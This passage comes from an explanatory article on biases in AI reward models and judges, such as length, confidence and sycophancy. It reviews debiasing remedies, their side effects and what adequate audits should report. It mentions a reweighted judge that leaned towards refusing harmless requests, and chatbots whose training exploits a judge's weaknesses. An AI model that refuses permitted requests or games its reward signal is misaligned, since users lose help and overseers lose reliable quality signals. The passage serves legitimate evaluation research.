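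The four runs with the larger penalty also varied a lot, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for TriviaQA accuracy. The experiment used only one chatbot, one judge and one set of prompts. The researchers chose the size of the penalty instead of fitting it to an audit set, so the experiment shows a harmful side effect but doesn't show an audit failing to catch one.

### Thirty published remedies

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reported the evidence needed to establish success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from a re-test by Lamparth's team. Another twelve improved the quality of answers a model wrote or a judge selected, but did not report what happened to a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen either did not measure the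 effect on quality or did not separate it from the effects of other changes.

The survey includes several of the remedies covered earlier. Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, then trained chatbots on the resulting judges. These chatbots won 57% of simulated comparisons with chatbots trained on the ordinary judges on the Stack data, but 44% on RLCD. Liu, Xiong and colleagues, who borrowed answers from other prompts, raised a chatbot's win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%. The only spurious feature they tracked in its answers was length, which was one of the features they were trying to remove.

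Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted the Skywork pairs but did not train a chatbot. Their judge's accuracy on one easy part of the safety questions fell by 44 points. They traced the fall to pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. Reweighting made those pairs count for less, so the judge leaned towards refusals of harmless requests. The problem was visible on the benchmark itself, but only in a breakdown by subject and difficulty.

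For most of the 30 remedies in the survey, the published evidence fits a clean success, a contaminated one or a harmful substitution about equally well. This does not show that the remedies failed, because the survey applies a standard that the same paper introduces, and most of these works came out before anyone had proposed it.

### Judges that only rank finished answers

Many judges are never used to train a model. A company may use one to compare two chatbots, whose answers don't change in response to the judge's verdicts. The theorem doesn't apply to such a judge if the developer audits it on a fair sample of the answers it will rank, because the audit then measures the bias on the same kind of answers.

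A test for bias has to compare the same answers that the judge compares. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published calibration method, which fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it, on five reward models that each picked the best of 64 answers to every prompt. Across all answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, the mean absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a judge that selects an answer compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the mean absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the within-prompt figure rose from 0.076 to 0.096.

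The effect on the selected answers was mixed. On AlpacaEval, they did slightly worse than the uncorrected judge's choices for two reward models, slightly better for two, and about the same for the fifth. On GSM8K, one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%. The method from Fein and colleagues did better in the same test, improving the AlpacaEval choices of four of the five models, but the fifth model's choices won only 46.2% of the time against its uncorrected ones. (Lamparth and Fein are authors of both papers.)

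A more detailed audit can catch some failures that an overall average can hide. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) divides RewardBench into pairs where the preferred answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. Two existing remedies for length bias often raised accuracy when the shorter answer was preferred and lowered it when the longer one was. Counterfactual augmentation also risks this overcorrection.

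Testing beyond the audit set matters much more when the judge is used to train a chatbot. *RewardBench 2* found that scores on its benchmark strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, but that success in reinforcement learning also depends on whether the judge and the chatbot come from the same family of models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 was even negatively correlated with how good a chatbot the reward model trained, and was a much worse guide than accuracy on the training prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a likely reason. During training, a judge scores only the training prompts and the chatbot's own current answers, and both can differ substantially from the prompts and answers in a benchmark.

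A judge used to rank chatbots can also influence how they are trained. If developers tune their chatbots to do well on a leaderboard, the answers will shift towards whatever the leaderboard's judge scores highly, and an audit on last year's answers will no longer be representative.

### The cost of training a chatbot to test a judge

A short chatbot training run with each judge may be enough to compare two judges. *EnGRICH* (2026) compared reward models by training a chatbot on each for 100 steps. The prompts, starting model and settings were the same, so only the judge differed, and the final evaluation used evaluators independent of the judges. Lamparth and colleagues used 600 steps for their length experiment, and ran everything in their paper either through paid access to models or on a single GPU. Another test, having the judge pick the best of 64 answers, requires no chatbot training.

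However, testing two versions of a judge on two starting models, with four runs of each combination, means training 16 chatbots. Someone then has to assess whether the answers improved, which in a specialist field may cost more than the computing. A short run could also miss a change that develops slowly, and selecting from a fixed set of answers exploits a judge's weaknesses less than long training does. For a small judge that a company will use only to sort transcripts, a good audit on those transcripts makes more sense.

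### When the audit set comes from the old domain

Part of Lamparth and colleagues' argument applies directly to a judge that moves to a new subject or language, although they don't test that case. Linear reliance depends on the audit set as well as on the judge, so a correction can be right for one set of answers and wrong for another. In one of their mathematical examples, the judge's score includes L + L², where L is length relative to the average. Among answers of roughly average length, the judge scores longer ones higher, and the regression gives length a weight of +1. Among answers that are 1.5 standard deviations shorter, it mostly scores shorter ones higher, and the weight is −1.4, so subtracting it adds a bonus for length. With the same starting model, the correction from the average-length answers lowers true quality by 0.10, and the correction from the shorter answers raises it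 by 0.14.

Extending this to a change of domain is an inference. A developer who fits a correction on general chat and then uses the judge on law is applying the correction to a different set of answers, even before any training begins. In the four-answer example, the audit found no reliance on length. Yet the corrected judge prefers the longer answer by 0.6 if nearly all answers in the new domain are confident, as worked solutions in mathematics tend to be, and the shorter one by 0.6 if nearly all are hedged, as careful medical advice might be. This would also affect a judge that only ranks answers.

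Repeating the audit on answers from the target domain would reveal the problem. Measuring how much the judge relies on the feature requires only the answers and the judge's scores, but finding out whether the feature is spurious there also requires labels. Aligning the two domains, as DIAL does, wouldn't remove the need for this audit, because an aligned judge can still be biased. If the developer later trains a chatbot in the new domain, its answers will shift again, this time away from the target audit set.

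### What an adequate test would report

An adequate test would measure several biases at once, including ones the remedy doesn't target. *Judging the Judges* (2026) shows how to do this for prompted judges. It uses pairs whose correct verdict is a tie, such as two identical answers for position bias, and scores each bias as

b = P(judge picks the version with the feature) − P(judge picks the other).

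The benchmark covers position, length, formatting and self-preference. It reports a confidence interval for every score, as well as the judge's agreement with people. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Passing such a test shows only that a remedy did not increase any of the other biases the test measures.

The test would also need human labels from the target domain, because the right amount of measured bias is not always zero. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which evaluates spoken conversation, language-model judges had a length bias of 17.3 points and human judges had one of 12.9. Removing the models' length bias entirely would widen their gap from the human judges from 4.4 points to 12.9. The labels don't show whether people prefer longer replies for good reasons, so the developer should also ask some annotators to explain their choices, or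 have experts check a sample.

If the judge will be used to train a model or select answers, the test has to report the quality of the resulting answers and the change in every feature on the list, for both the original and the corrected judge. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting models from different families and a measure of quality that doesn't share the judge's scoring criteria. They also suggest reporting the spread of the judge's scores before and after the correction, to show any change of scale.

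When a bias correction lowers the quality of answers, one recommendation is to try several fractions of it and measure quality at each. If a half-strength length correction beats no correction, the full correction was too strong. If every fraction makes the answers worse, length probably carried information that the judge needed, and the developer should stop treating it as spurious in that domain.
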